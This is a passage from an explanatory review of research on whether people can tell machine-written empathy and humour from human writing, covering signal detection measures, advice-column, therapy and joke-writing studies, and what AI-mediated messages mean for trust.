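# Can people tell simulated emotion from human emotion, and what follows for trust?

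## What counts as detecting simulated emotion, and how is it measured?

Simulated emotion is emotional or humorous expression that a machine produces, such as a chatbot's condolences, a joke written on request, or a synthetic voice that sounds upset. Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to users, produce the written kind. Speech and image generators add voices and faces. The term covers only the expression. Experiments on human judges cannot settle whether the machine also has anything like a feeling.

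Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, cite surveys in which 52% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 regularly used AI as a conversation partner, and a third of UK citizens had used it for emotional support. Those users generally know they are talking to an AI, but people reading an email, a dating profile or an online review often don't know whether a human wrote it. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether such readers can tell. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found accuracy rates from 28% (20 language instructors judging translations) to 100% (two poetry critics). Ramos did not average them, because the studies differed too much in design, material and participants. Interpreting any of these figures requires knowing what the judges were judging and how the researchers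 scored it.

### Source, feeling and quality

Suppose someone receives this message after a funeral: "I keep thinking about your dad's terrible fishing stories." They can ask who or what wrote it, whether anyone felt anything while writing it, and whether it is a good message. Source detection means answering only the first question.

Whether a person or an AI wrote a message is a separate question from whether the sender felt what it says. A manager can copy a line from a sympathy card and feel nothing. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) analyses accounts of romantic messaging in which people most often described AI as a translator for feelings they had but could not put into words. Some also used the model to work out what they felt. Such messages cannot be cleanly labelled human or AI, and a correct guess that a model chose the words would not show that the sender was insincere.

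Judging the quality of a reply is also different from judging whether a human wrote it. In the first experiment of *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), 54 raters gave AI replies an average compassion score of 4.08, against 3.50 for selected human replies. This preference is not evidence that the raters mistook the AI for a person. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) found that when they instructed a model to use empathy in its relationship advice, readers rated the advice as more empathic but less human.

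### The facets of empathy

Much of this research concerns empathy, a word that covers several things. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, distinguish these:

- Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person feels.
- Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling, while still knowing whose feeling it is.
- Motivational empathy is concern for the other person's welfare and a readiness to act on it.

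A friend who notices that someone is sad shows cognitive empathy. A friend who becomes sad too shows emotional empathy, and one who wants to help shows motivational empathy.

Experiments measure perceived empathy, which is how understanding, feeling and caring a reply seems to its reader. Festor and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that the writer of a piece of advice "seems to detect" the other person's emotional state, seems to experience similar emotions or situations, and seems motivated to engage empathetically. Since the item on emotional empathy mentions situations as well as emotions, a reader could agree with it because the writer seems to have been through a breakup, without thinking that the writer feels anything now.

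The facets depend on the sender to different degrees. A reply can correctly identify someone's grief whoever wrote it, but "I feel this with you" is false if the sender doesn't feel it. Rubin and colleagues therefore expect machines to recognise emotion well, but see no sharing or caring behind the words. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports later experiments that fit this distinction. People who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic and supportive, and replies that stressed emotional sharing and care accounted for most of the effects.

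### Why an expression of feeling counts as evidence

Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. Saying "I'm sorry" may be enough between people who already trust each other, but otherwise the words need supporting evidence. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) use the term "mental proof" for an observable action that certifies a hidden fact about the performer's mind, and they use the sincere apology as an example.

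The effort a message takes is part of the evidence that its sender cares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thoughtful apology takes three hours to write. A friend who would spend up to ten hours on it will write it, and one who would spend at most two will not, so the injured party can infer from the apology that the writer cares. This inference still holds if a tool cuts the time to two and a half hours, but it fails at an hour and a half, because the indifferent friend will then write too. The apology is evidence of caring only if it takes longer than an insincere sender would spend, and writing one with an LLM takes about a minute.

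The rest of the proof is the knowledge that an apology shows. A good apology describes what happened, names the harm and acknowledges the norm that the offender broke. Someone who had not thought about the injured person would struggle to do this, so a detailed and accurate apology shows understanding as well as effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that an apology needs both, and that it fails if it is heartfelt but misunderstands the offence, or if it is accurate but looks effortless. A well-prompted model can supply convincing detail for someone who has done little of the thinking.

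*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) applies the same reasoning to everyday warmth. It argues that the work of putting a feeling into words helps to authenticate it, and that without this work a recipient cannot distinguish someone who feels something from someone who merely knows that the occasion calls for it. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that human empathy helps the recipient judge how close the other person is and how likely they are to be there later. Perry's conference abstract, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), reports experiments that varied the effort of the person telling a story and of the person responding. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. Because this effect depends on perceived effort, a sender who hides a model's help can still get credit for effort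 they did not make.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (*In praise of empathic AI*) put less weight on what an expression proves than on how it makes people feel, and argue that machines' empathic expressions could improve human welfare despite serious pitfalls. The disagreement is largely about what the recipient needs. Someone seeking comfort may not need a sender with intentions, but a person deciding whether to forgive someone does.

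In theory, if messages are easy to imitate, genuine ones should lose value too, because a reader who cannot tell them apart has to trust both less. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, express this as a weighted average, in which the reader's impression of the sender should move closer to the impression of a known AI user the more likely it seems that a model wrote the message. They tested this on 647 Americans, who read an email from a fictional "Alex" (ChatGPT had written every version). Readers who learned that AI had written the email judged Alex harshly. Readers who got no information judged Alex just as favourably as those who believed Alex had written it alone, even though nearly half the sample had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. So, at least in late 2024, readers did not lower their opinion of a sender for possible AI use unless something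 prompted them to.

### How researchers test source detection

In the simplest test, a judge sees one item at a time and labels it "human" or "AI". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call this a yes/no task. Judges have different thresholds for how machine-like an item must seem before they label it "AI".

In a paired choice, the judge sees a human item and a machine item together and picks out the machine's, so the result doesn't depend on the judge's threshold for calling a single item machine-made. Comparison also makes the task easier. Under the usual statistical assumptions, an unbiased judge who scores 74% on single items would score about 82% on pairs, so percentages from the two designs are not directly comparable.

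Rating scales measure how confident readers are in their judgments. Kleinberg and colleagues used a five-point scale, from "definitely AI-generated" through "not sure" to "definitely human-written". Such a scale records when a reader leans only slightly toward the right answer, which a forced verdict does not.

In a live conversation the judge can ask questions. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use an idea from cryptography to explain why this should help. Someone writing a proof has to answer every possible question in advance, while a questioner can base each question on the last answer. But this helps only if the judge asks questions, and people in ordinary conversation rarely interrogate each other.

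In all these tests, researchers usually tell judges that a machine may be present, which is a large hint. To avoid giving this warning, researchers can wait until afterwards to ask about the source, or they can observe how people treat the sender, as Zhu and Molnar did. In one conversation experiment in the review by Ramos, accuracy was 85% with a warning and 52% without.

Festor and colleagues took advice written by humans and by an LLM and, regardless of its true source, told some readers that a human had written it, others that an AI had, and the rest nothing. Varying the source and the label independently separates the effect of the words from the label effect, which is the change in people's response to identical content when they believe it came from a machine. Although this design resembles a detection test, it does not show whether readers could have identified the source unaided.

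### Accuracy, discriminability and bias

Most studies report accuracy, the percentage of correct verdicts, but two judges with the same accuracy can make different errors. Suppose each judge sees 100 machine items and 100 human items. Judge A calls 90 of the machine items "AI", but also 50 of the human ones. Judge B calls only 50 of the machine items "AI", and 10 of the human ones. Both get 140 out of 200 right, or 70%, but A would mistake half of all human correspondents for AI, while B would mistake only a tenth of them but miss half of the machines.

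Accuracy mixes a judge's ability to tell machine items from human ones with the judge's tendency to favour one answer whatever the item is. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. It assumes that every item gives the judge some impression of machine-likeness, and that the impressions from human and machine items form two overlapping bell curves, with machine items giving stronger impressions on average. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), the usual measure of discriminability. The tendency to favour one answer is called response bias, and its measure, c, is the distance from the neutral point between the curves to the judge's threshold for answering "machine".

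Let H be the share of machine items that the judge calls "AI", and F the share of human items that the judge wrongly calls "AI". The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine items called "AI" | 90% | 50% |
| Human items called "AI" | 50% | 10% |
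| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| c | −0.64 (favours "AI") | +0.64 (favours "human") |
| Accuracy, half the items machine-made | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, a tenth machine-made | 54% | 86% |

The two judges are equally good at telling machine from human, but one leans toward answering "machine" and the other toward "human". The bottom row shows that their shared 70% score depended on an even mix of machine and human items.

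Two observers can also be equally accurate but differ in ability. The University of Birmingham's course notes *Signal Detection Theory* compare two observers who are both right 80% of the time. One has a d′ of 1.68 and no bias, while the other has a d′ of 2.36 but a strong bias that lowers their score.

Real judges do lean. Readers in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (2024) did only slightly better than chance, and they mistook AI text for human text more often than the reverse. The 37 children in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* also over-used the answer "human", and their average d′ was −0.08, which amounts to almost no ability to discriminate. For comparison, adults listening to generic AI voices in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) reached 1.30, about the level of judges A and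 B. (Both of those studies count a correct "human" verdict as the hit. Swapping the roles reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ alone.)

The measure d′ is free of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and a plain yes/no test can't show whether they are. Rating scales can, and they also yield the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen human item is rated more human than a randomly chosen machine item, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC equals the score the same judge should get in a paired choice, and for judges A and B it would be about 0.82. In the first relationship-advice experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues, the AUC was 0.83 under ordinary instructions and 0.62 under instructions to sound human. Those figures are based on ratings averaged over roughly three readers per text, so a single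 reader would probably do somewhat worse.

### What an "AI" verdict is worth

Someone who suspects that a machine wrote a message they received wants to know how likely they are to be right. That depends on the base rate, which is the share of similar messages that machines write.

How often an "AI" verdict is right depends partly on how many of the messages machines wrote. For example, a judge might correctly flag 60% of machine messages and wrongly flag 40% of human ones. If machines wrote 500 of 1,000 messages, the judge flags 300 machine messages and 200 human ones, so an "AI" verdict is right 60% of the time. If machines wrote only 100, the judge flags 60 machine messages and 360 of the 900 human ones, so the verdict is right about 14% of the time (60 of 420). The judge's overall accuracy is 60% in both cases, but labeling every message "human" would be 90% accurate in the second.

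Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of human and machine items, which makes "AI" verdicts look more reliable than they would be where machine messages are rarer. If only a tenth of messages came from machines, judge A's "AI" verdicts would be right about 17% of the time and judge B's about 36%, although the two judges discriminate equally well. B's "AI" verdicts are more credible because B makes fewer of them, but B also mistakes half of the machine messages for human ones.

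## Can readers tell machine-written empathy from human empathy?

Readers can often tell a chatbot's relationship advice from an ordinary person's. They do much worse when the model has instructions to sound human, and barely better than guessing when the human replies come from newspaper columnists or therapists. Most of the evidence concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and offered through ChatGPT. Readers found its successor, GPT-5, harder to spot.

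### Ordinary people and GPT-4

Kleinberg and colleagues ran five linked studies on this question. In the first, 530 online participants wrote advice to a friend who was about to confront a partner and perhaps break up. The scenario varied between writers in whether the couple was straight or gay, had been together three months or 20 years, and faced cheating or a move to another continent. GPT-4 wrote another 530 pieces from the same instructions.

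Some writers received only the task, while others were also told that readers would later try to identify the AI-generated advice and that their goal was to seem human. The model also wrote under both sets of instructions. Then 428 new participants read ten texts each and rated how human each one seemed on a five-point scale.

The AUC fell from 0.83 under the plain instructions to 0.62 under the instructions to sound human, and the whole drop came from the model's ratings. The model's average humanness rating rose by 39%, while the human writers' rose by less than 3%, too little to distinguish from no change.

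A repeat with new writers gave almost the same figures for advice, 0.88 and 0.63. Some of the writers instead described a friend's troubled relationship without giving advice, which they felt called for less empathy (4.9 on a seven-point scale, against 5.6 for advice). Readers could hardly tell the human descriptions from the machine-written ones. The AUC was 0.60 under plain instructions and 0.65 under instructions to sound human, a difference that could easily be chance.

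Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that human writers have an advantage when a task needs empathy. But the description and advice tasks also differ in other ways. A description mostly restates details that the researchers supplied, which leaves little room for a person's own voice or a model's usual patterns. Advice needs an opening, a tone and some opinion about what to do, and GPT-4 often opened with the unusual greeting "dear friend".

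In the third study, some of the 360 writers were told to avoid sounding like a language model, since "sound human" may be a confusing thing to ask of a human. The new instruction didn't help the human writers either, while GPT-4 benefited about equally from both. The AUC was 0.88 with plain instructions, 0.69 when writers tried to sound human, and 0.70 when they tried not to sound like a model.

When asked how they had approached the task, 60% of the human writers described taking the friend's perspective, and the mix of strategies was similar whatever the instructions. People who were trying to sound human apparently did what they would have done anyway. They reported high motivation, but everyone earned the same fee, so they had no financial reason to try harder. Their texts averaged about 3.5 on the humanness scale, halfway between "not sure" and "likely human-written", which left plenty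 of room for improvement.

The third study also compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a few months later, and found no difference in how human their advice seemed. This is weak evidence about how detection changes as models improve, because it covers only one small step between two models from the same company.

### What one reader could manage

These AUCs overstate how well a single reader would do, because averaging about three people's ratings reduces the effect of any one person's odd judgement. The researchers also analysed the individual ratings and found the same differences between conditions, but that analysis does not give an AUC for a single reader.

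A rough calculation can put limits on a lone reader's AUC, assuming that ratings are normally distributed and readers err independently. If readers of the same text always agreed, averaging their ratings would change nothing, and a lone reader in the first study would also reach 0.83. If instead ratings of texts from the same source differed only because of the readers, a lone reader's AUC would be about 0.70 under plain instructions and 0.57 when the writers were trying to sound human.

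Given these limits, a single reader shown one piece of advice by an ordinary person and one by GPT-4 with no special instructions would correctly identify the machine's between 70% and 83% of the time. If GPT-4 had been instructed to sound human, the reader would identify its advice between 57% and 62% of the time.

### Seeming empathic and seeming human

If readers recognise human advice by its empathy, a model's advice should seem more human when it is more empathic. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this in their fourth study with 672 pieces of advice by GPT-4o. Half of the prompts explained cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy and told the model to use all three. Half told it to sound human. Prompts could contain both instructions, either one alone, or neither. One group of readers judged whether a human or a machine wrote the advice, and another rated its empathy.

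Asking the model for empathy raised perceived cognitive empathy by 0.90 standard deviations, emotional empathy by 0.64 and motivational empathy by 0.29, but lowered the average humanness rating from 3.02 to 2.62. The instruction to sound human raised humanness from 2.60 to 3.04 and had no general effect on empathy. The two effects on humanness were about equal in size and did not interact, so a model given both instructions seemed about as human as a model given neither. The study included no human-written advice, so it cannot show how well readers would have told the model from a person.

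The fifth study used software to compare about 2,500 texts from the earlier experiments. To sound human, GPT-4 had swapped "dear friend" for "hey", used more chat slang and more common words, and referred to itself more often. It had not used more of the vocabulary that a standard dictionary associates with empathic concern. (By that measure the human writers were the more empathic ones throughout.)

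The software could also separate the sources almost perfectly using only how common a text's words were, with an AUC of 0.96 for plain instructions and 0.92 for instructions to sound human. Telling the model to sound human therefore removed very little of the difference between its writing and a person's. Readers rated texts with plainer words as more human, but this tendency was only about half as strong when the writers were trying to sound human.

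Some machine texts also fooled people more than the averages suggest. From the texts written to sound human, Festor and colleagues selected the 50 by people and the 50 by GPT-4 that readers had rated most human. The human texts had scored 4.87 out of 5 and the GPT-4 texts 4.40, which is well above "likely human-written". Some of that was luck, because each text had only about three readers and the researchers chose the highest scores. New readers would probably be less sure.

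New readers then rated the empathy of these 100 pieces. They scored the machine's advice higher on cognitive empathy (4.08 against 3.56) and motivational empathy (4.23 against 3.92), but their ratings of emotional empathy did not differ reliably. Machine advice can therefore seem more understanding and caring than human advice even without an obviously machine-like style.

Readers also seem to find AI replies compassionate even when the style is recognizably a machine's. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025), a small University of Cambridge study, compared replies by ChatGPT 3.5 and Anthropic's Claude with replies by British healthcare workers. Thirty people rated the compassion of each reply in nine scenarios. Both chatbots averaged 4.1 out of 5, and the healthcare workers averaged 2.6. Depending on the scenario, between 30% and 80% of the raters correctly identified which of two replies came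 from an AI, with an average of 60%.

The AI reply that raters most often recognised was written by Claude to someone who was ill and had to postpone a trip. It offered food, medicine and company, and scored 4.3 for compassion. The human reply to the same scenario called the change of plan a chance "to catch up on family gossip". The study concludes from the high scores for recognisable AI replies that people are comfortable with AI-generated content. That goes too far, because the raters scored each reply's compassion before anyone asked them about its source, and may not have been thinking about machines. Longer replies also tended to score higher, and length accounted for 48% of the variation in average scores.

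*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that the support models offer to strangers online is popular but formulaic. Coldness is therefore a poor sign that a machine wrote a sympathetic reply.

### Columnists and therapists

The human writers in Kleinberg's studies were members of the public, but Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) used professional columnists in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They took 50 questions from ten newspaper advice columns, such as Dear Abby and Miss Manners, and in June 2023 simply asked GPT-4 to respond to them. They kept its first answer to each question and deleted giveaways such as "I am a chatbot".

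Each of 404 participants saw one question with two answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a human, and chose the better answer and the more empathetic one. The researchers told them only afterwards that a computer had written one of the answers, and asked which. 54% chose correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. ChatGPT's answers averaged 281 words and the human answers 142, so the researchers repeated the survey with 401 people and answers of matching length. This time 49% were right. In both surveys most participants found ChatGPT's answer more empathetic, but 77% in the first and 85% in the second would rather have a human answer their own questions.

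These results are now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT had been public for about seven months at the time, and many readers probably had little experience with its style.

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists* (named after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist), gave the human side more help. Thirteen experts, most of them clinical psychologists, replied to short scenarios from couple therapy, knowing that they were competing with ChatGPT, and then voted for each other's best replies. The researchers prompted ChatGPT with a description of what makes therapy effective, told it that it would be competing against therapists, and voted for its best replies. For each of 18 scenarios, 830 Americans saw either the winning therapist's reply or ChatGPT's, and said whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written it.

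Readers correctly identified the therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time. Someone guessing would average a combined 100, whichever answer they favoured, so the excess over 100 shows how well readers could tell the replies apart. Here it was about seven points, which gives a d′ (a standard measure of discriminability) of about 0.18. Hatch and colleagues instead stress how close the two percentages are, but the gap between them measures response bias, here a slight lean towards answering "human". The paper's conclusion is right, but its main comparison does not establish it.

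Accuracy also varied widely between scenarios. In one, 64% of readers recognised the therapist's reply and 75% recognised ChatGPT's, for a d′ of about 1.0. In another, the figures were 33% and 49%, which is worse than guessing. The experiment had many readers but only 36 texts, so a different set of winning replies might have given a noticeably different average.

Clinical training doesn't seem to help readers tell machine-written empathy from human empathy. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 licensed Swedish clinicians, nearly all psychologists, to compare AI and expert answers to readers' questions in a newspaper's mental-health column. The researchers told GPT-4 to imitate the column, gave it 20 earlier examples, and removed signs of AI writing, such as bullet points, from its answers.

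The clinicians identified the author correctly 45% of the time, and they rated the machine's answers higher on emotional and motivational empathy. They also gave much higher empathy ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. The study had only six test questions, one columnist wrote most of the expert answers, and recruitment stopped before reaching the planned number. Still, with 104 pairs of answers, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so these clinicians' accuracy was probably well below 80%.

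Two addiction psychiatrists did hardly any better in a test reported in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026). Motivational interviewing is a counselling method in which the therapist draws out a client's own reasons for a change, such as quitting drinking. The researchers made three versions of each of 96 transcripts. The client's words stayed the same, while the therapist's came from a psychiatrist, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, or Gemma 3, a smaller Google model that anyone can download.

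The judges knew that two-thirds of the therapists were machines, so they could have scored 67% by answering "AI" every time, but their accuracy was 56%. Their d′, a measure of discrimination on which 0 means no ability to tell the two apart, was 0.17 for Gemini and 0.25 for Gemma. The same psychiatrist wrote all the human versions, which should have made the human's style easier to learn.

### Why the results disagree

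| Study | Human writers | Instructions to the model | What judges saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Online participants | Plain | One text at a time | AUC 0.83 to 0.88 (averaged ratings) |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Online participants | Sound human, or unlike a model | One text at a time | AUC 0.62 to 0.70 (averaged ratings) |
| *Empathy AI in healthcare* | Healthcare workers | Say what you would say | Pairs | 60% correct |
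| Howe and colleagues | Newspaper columnists | Plain | Pairs | 54% and 49% correct |
| Hatch and colleagues | Therapists, best replies only | Be a good therapist, and compete | One reply at a time | 54% correct |
| Franke Föyen and colleagues | Newspaper's experts | Imitate the column | Pairs | 45% correct |
| Jha and colleagues | One psychiatrist | Detailed counselling prompt | One transcript at a time | 56% correct, with two-thirds machine-made |

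The top row stands out. The most useful comparison is with the result of Howe and colleagues, because both teams used a version of GPT-4 with a plain prompt and lay readers. The scores are also comparable, since an AUC equals the expected score in a paired choice. Even the pessimistic estimate for a single reader of Kleinberg's texts, 70%, is far above the 54% of Howe and colleagues.

The most obvious difference is who wrote the human texts. Kleinberg's participants made about 0.8 spelling mistakes per 100 words, against 0.15 for GPT-4, and used a plainer vocabulary. Newspaper columnists are professionals with editors, so their answers probably show neither trait. Timing may also have contributed, because Kleinberg's readers had had longer to get to know ChatGPT's style. None of these experiments had the same readers compare both amateur and professional texts with the same model's, so the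 difference in writers is a likely but untested explanation.

If this is right, the high and low scores apply to different situations. Someone who wonders whether a friend really wrote a message is comparing a model's writing with an ordinary person's, and may judge fairly well if the friend pasted in a chatbot's default answer. The low scores are a better guide for someone reading an advice column or a therapist's written replies.

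The evidence about prompts is stronger, because Kleinberg and colleagues varied the instructions while keeping the task, the model and the pool of readers the same. Adding one paragraph to the prompt lowered the AUC from 0.83 most of the way to chance. Hatch, Franke Föyen, Jha and their colleagues all gave their models elaborate instructions, so we would expect the low detection scores in their studies. But readers can also fail to detect machine writing produced with a plain prompt, as they did in the study of columnists.

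Length seems to help readers little in telling machine-written replies from human ones. When Howe and colleagues halved the length of ChatGPT's answers, the share of correct choices changed by five percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. In the therapist contest, ChatGPT's replies were almost twice as long as the humans', and readers still barely recognised them.

Researchers also selected and edited many of these texts before anyone judged them. Voting for the best replies, deleting bullet points and removing "I am a chatbot" all make machine-written text harder to spot. These steps are still somewhat realistic, because a person who wanted to pass off a chatbot's sympathy as their own would probably do the same.

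The review by Ramos, which covers all kinds of writing, is weaker evidence for the pessimists than it seems. Only two of its 24 estimates for text were clearly above chance, but Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read. A small panel could therefore hardly ever count as clearly above chance. Even the result for two people who assessed personal statements for a physical therapy course did not count, although they identified the AI-generated ones with 97% and 99% accuracy. Many of the other 22 estimates are thus inconclusive and don't show that the judges were guessing.

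### Newer models

The most recent evidence concerns GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and none of these experiments used a model released in 2026. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 in tests on 3,824 people. The texts explained what characters were thinking in short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. The study therefore tested the understanding side of empathy, but not comfort or concern. Each judge saw one human and one AI explanation of the same story and had to identify either the AI's or the human's.

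With GPT-4, d′ was 1.36 for people asked to find the AI's answer and 1.10 for people asked to find the human's. With GPT-5, the figures fell to 0.77 and 0.27. The size of the difference between the two questions is strange, since identifying one answer in a pair also identifies the other. These results come from individual choices rather than averaged ratings, so they directly describe an individual reader.

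Zhao and colleagues then asked whether GPT-5's answers had become indistinguishable from human ones or people were missing the remaining differences. A simple statistical model, using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, separated GPT-4's answers from human ones with 98% accuracy and GPT-5's with 93%. GPT-5, acting as judge, reached a d′ of about 2. So most of the distinguishing information was still in the text, but people weren't using it. Their best clue to GPT-4 had been that its answers were longer than human ones, a difference that had largely disappeared with GPT-5.

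People can also notice the remaining differences but draw the wrong conclusion about which text is the machine's. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, three raters compared treatment plans by GPT-5 with plans by experts, each a graded list of feared situations for a patient to face. They identified GPT-5's plan in only 17 of 54 comparisons, significantly worse than guessing. One rater was right once in 18 attempts. Someone guessing would almost never do that badly, so this rater could evidently tell the two kinds of plan apart but mistook GPT-5's plans for the experts'.

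## Can people tell machine humour from human humour?

Almost nobody has properly tested whether people can tell a current model's jokes from a person's. The clearest test used GPT-2, a weak language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and people recognised most of its jokes. Newer models can be as funny as many human writers. Few of the researchers who showed this asked the audience who had written the jokes, and one who did ask showed people only a machine's jokes.

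### Blaming the machine for bad jokes

In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, Bower and Steyvers (2021) showed 43 people 80 jokes in random order. Sixty came from a Reddit joke forum, and GPT-2, trained on posts from the same forum, wrote the other 20. Participants rated how funny each joke was and labelled it "definitely human", "probably human", "probably AI" or "definitely AI".

They recognised 79% of the machine's jokes and 68% of the human ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.27, and the four-step answers give an AUC of about 0.78. Both figures come from individual answers, not averaged ratings. Even so, most of the "AI" verdicts (837 of 1,519) were wrong, because human jokes outnumbered machine jokes three to one.

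People seem to have used a joke's quality to guess whether a human or an AI wrote it. The human jokes averaged 2.6 out of 5 for funniness, and GPT-2's averaged 1.4. Human jokes that participants called "definitely human" averaged 3.2, while those they called "definitely AI" averaged 1.3. When a human joke scored below 3, participants attributed it to the AI about half the time. The researchers had told them that the AI was "still in the early stages of development", which probably encouraged this.

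Judging by how funny a joke is can help readers guess whether a person or a machine wrote it only while machines are worse at jokes. If machine jokes are as funny as human ones, funniness doesn't help. If machine jokes are funnier, a reader who assumes people wrote the best jokes will do worse than chance.

### The gap in funniness closes

By late 2023, the gap had closed for some kinds of written jokes. Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, gave 105 Americans and ChatGPT 3.5 the same nine prompts. Some asked for a funny meaning for an acronym, such as "C.O.W.", some for a funny answer to a question, such as the worst activity for a first date, and the rest for an honest insult, such as one about a friend's terrible singing.

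Another 200 people rated the answers from 0 to 6 without knowing which ones ChatGPT wrote. ChatGPT averaged 2.63 and the human writers 2.20, and about 70% of the raters gave ChatGPT the higher average. The human writers were online workers paid $2.58 for the whole task, so they were not a demanding standard.

The second study used a higher standard of comparison, headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. The researchers gave ChatGPT 50 of them and asked for 20 more in the same style. Students gave the real headlines an average rating of 2.49 and ChatGPT's 2.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highest-rated headline was ChatGPT's "Local Man Discovers New Emotion, Still Can't Describe It Properly".

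Performed jokes gave similar results. In *Evaluating Humor Generation in an Improvisational Comedy Setting* (Winters and Van der Stockt, 2024), three comedians on Dutch-language television each performed a joke of their own and one by GPT-4 for every audience suggestion. Forty raters preferred the human joke in 35% of comparisons and the machine's in 30%, and scored the two equally in the rest.

The developer of Witscript, a joke-writing program that uses OpenAI's models, and a colleague measured laughter instead of asking for ratings. Witscript and a professional writer for a late-night television show each wrote jokes on eight news topics. A comedian in North Hollywood, who didn't know which jokes were the program's, performed four jokes from each source to an audience of 35. At a second show, to an audience of 15, the comedian told the other source's joke on each topic. The researchers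 measured the laughter after each joke by adding up its loudness over time.

Witscript's jokes averaged 106 on this measure at the first show, against 104 for the writer's. At the second show they averaged 66 against 99. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with four jokes on each side that means little, as the researchers acknowledge. They rest their case on the fact that some of the program's jokes beat some of the professional's, including the joke that got the most laughter at the first show. This does show that the program can write a joke that works in a comedy club. It doesn't show that it is as good as the professional, especially as the developer had picked the best joke for each topic from everything the program wrote. (The professional also submitted only a personal best.)

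Memes are the best-known case of machines outscoring people on average. In *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, Wu, Weber and Müller (2025) asked people to caption familiar meme images, either alone or with help from GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o caption the same images by itself. Then 98 other people rated 150 memes of each kind. The memes GPT-4o made alone scored highest on average for humour, creativity and how likely people were to share them, but people working alone made most of the four funniest.

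Wu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to produce humour that appeals to a broad audience, while people draw on personal experience and can still be wittier. Their data support this only weakly, because the model's advantage came mainly from memes about work, with no significant differences for food or sport, and four memes are too few to establish who makes the best ones. The pattern was reversed on Dutch-language television, where the comedians' own jokes scored slightly higher on average but GPT-4's received more votes for best joke.

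None of these four teams reports asking the audience who had written the material. The comedian performing Witscript's jokes even had a cover story that a friend had written some of them. People could find human and machine jokes equally funny and still be able to tell them apart, so the results show that quality has become a poor clue to the source, but not whether people have other clues.

Repetition is one possible clue that jokes come from a machine. Gorenz and Schwarz report that other researchers asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, with small changes in wording, and got many of the same jokes back. A reader would need more than one joke from the same model to notice this, but 25 might be enough.

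### A guessing test with only one right answer

*Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor* (Joshi, 2025) tested whether people can tell machine jokes from human ones. In the experiment, 174 online workers, split into six groups, each rated 25 jokes. The human jokes came from a book of clean jokes, and the machine jokes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. One group also guessed who had written each joke. They were right 43% of the time, and their confidence averaged 3.9 out of 5. Joshi concludes that people cannot identify machine jokes better than chance.

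A detection test needs a mixture of human and machine jokes, but by Joshi's description of the groups, the people who guessed the jokes' source saw only Claude's. Two other groups did rate a mixture, though Joshi's conference slides confirm that nobody asked them to guess.

All we know, then, is that the guessers called 43% of the machine jokes "AI" and 57% "human". To calculate d′, we would also need to know how often they would have called a human joke "AI":

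- If the answer is also 43%, d′ is zero and they could not tell the two apart.
- If it is 10%, d′ is about 1.1, not far below the figure for GPT-2's jokes.
- If it is 60%, d′ is about −0.4, and they tended to mistake human jokes for the machine's.

The 43% is consistent with all three cases. It may reflect only a bias towards answering "human". The right benchmark here is also not 50%, since someone who always answered "AI" would score 100%.

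Stock jokes also complicate these tests. Joshi ends the slides by asking the audience whether a human or an AI wrote the joke about the scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field". That pun is much older than language models. If a model repeats an old joke, a listener who answers "human" is wrong about what produced this copy but right that a person made up the joke. Gorenz and Schwarz partly avoided this problem by searching online for ChatGPT's headlines, and found no sign that it had copied them.

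### Does a joke make a message seem human?

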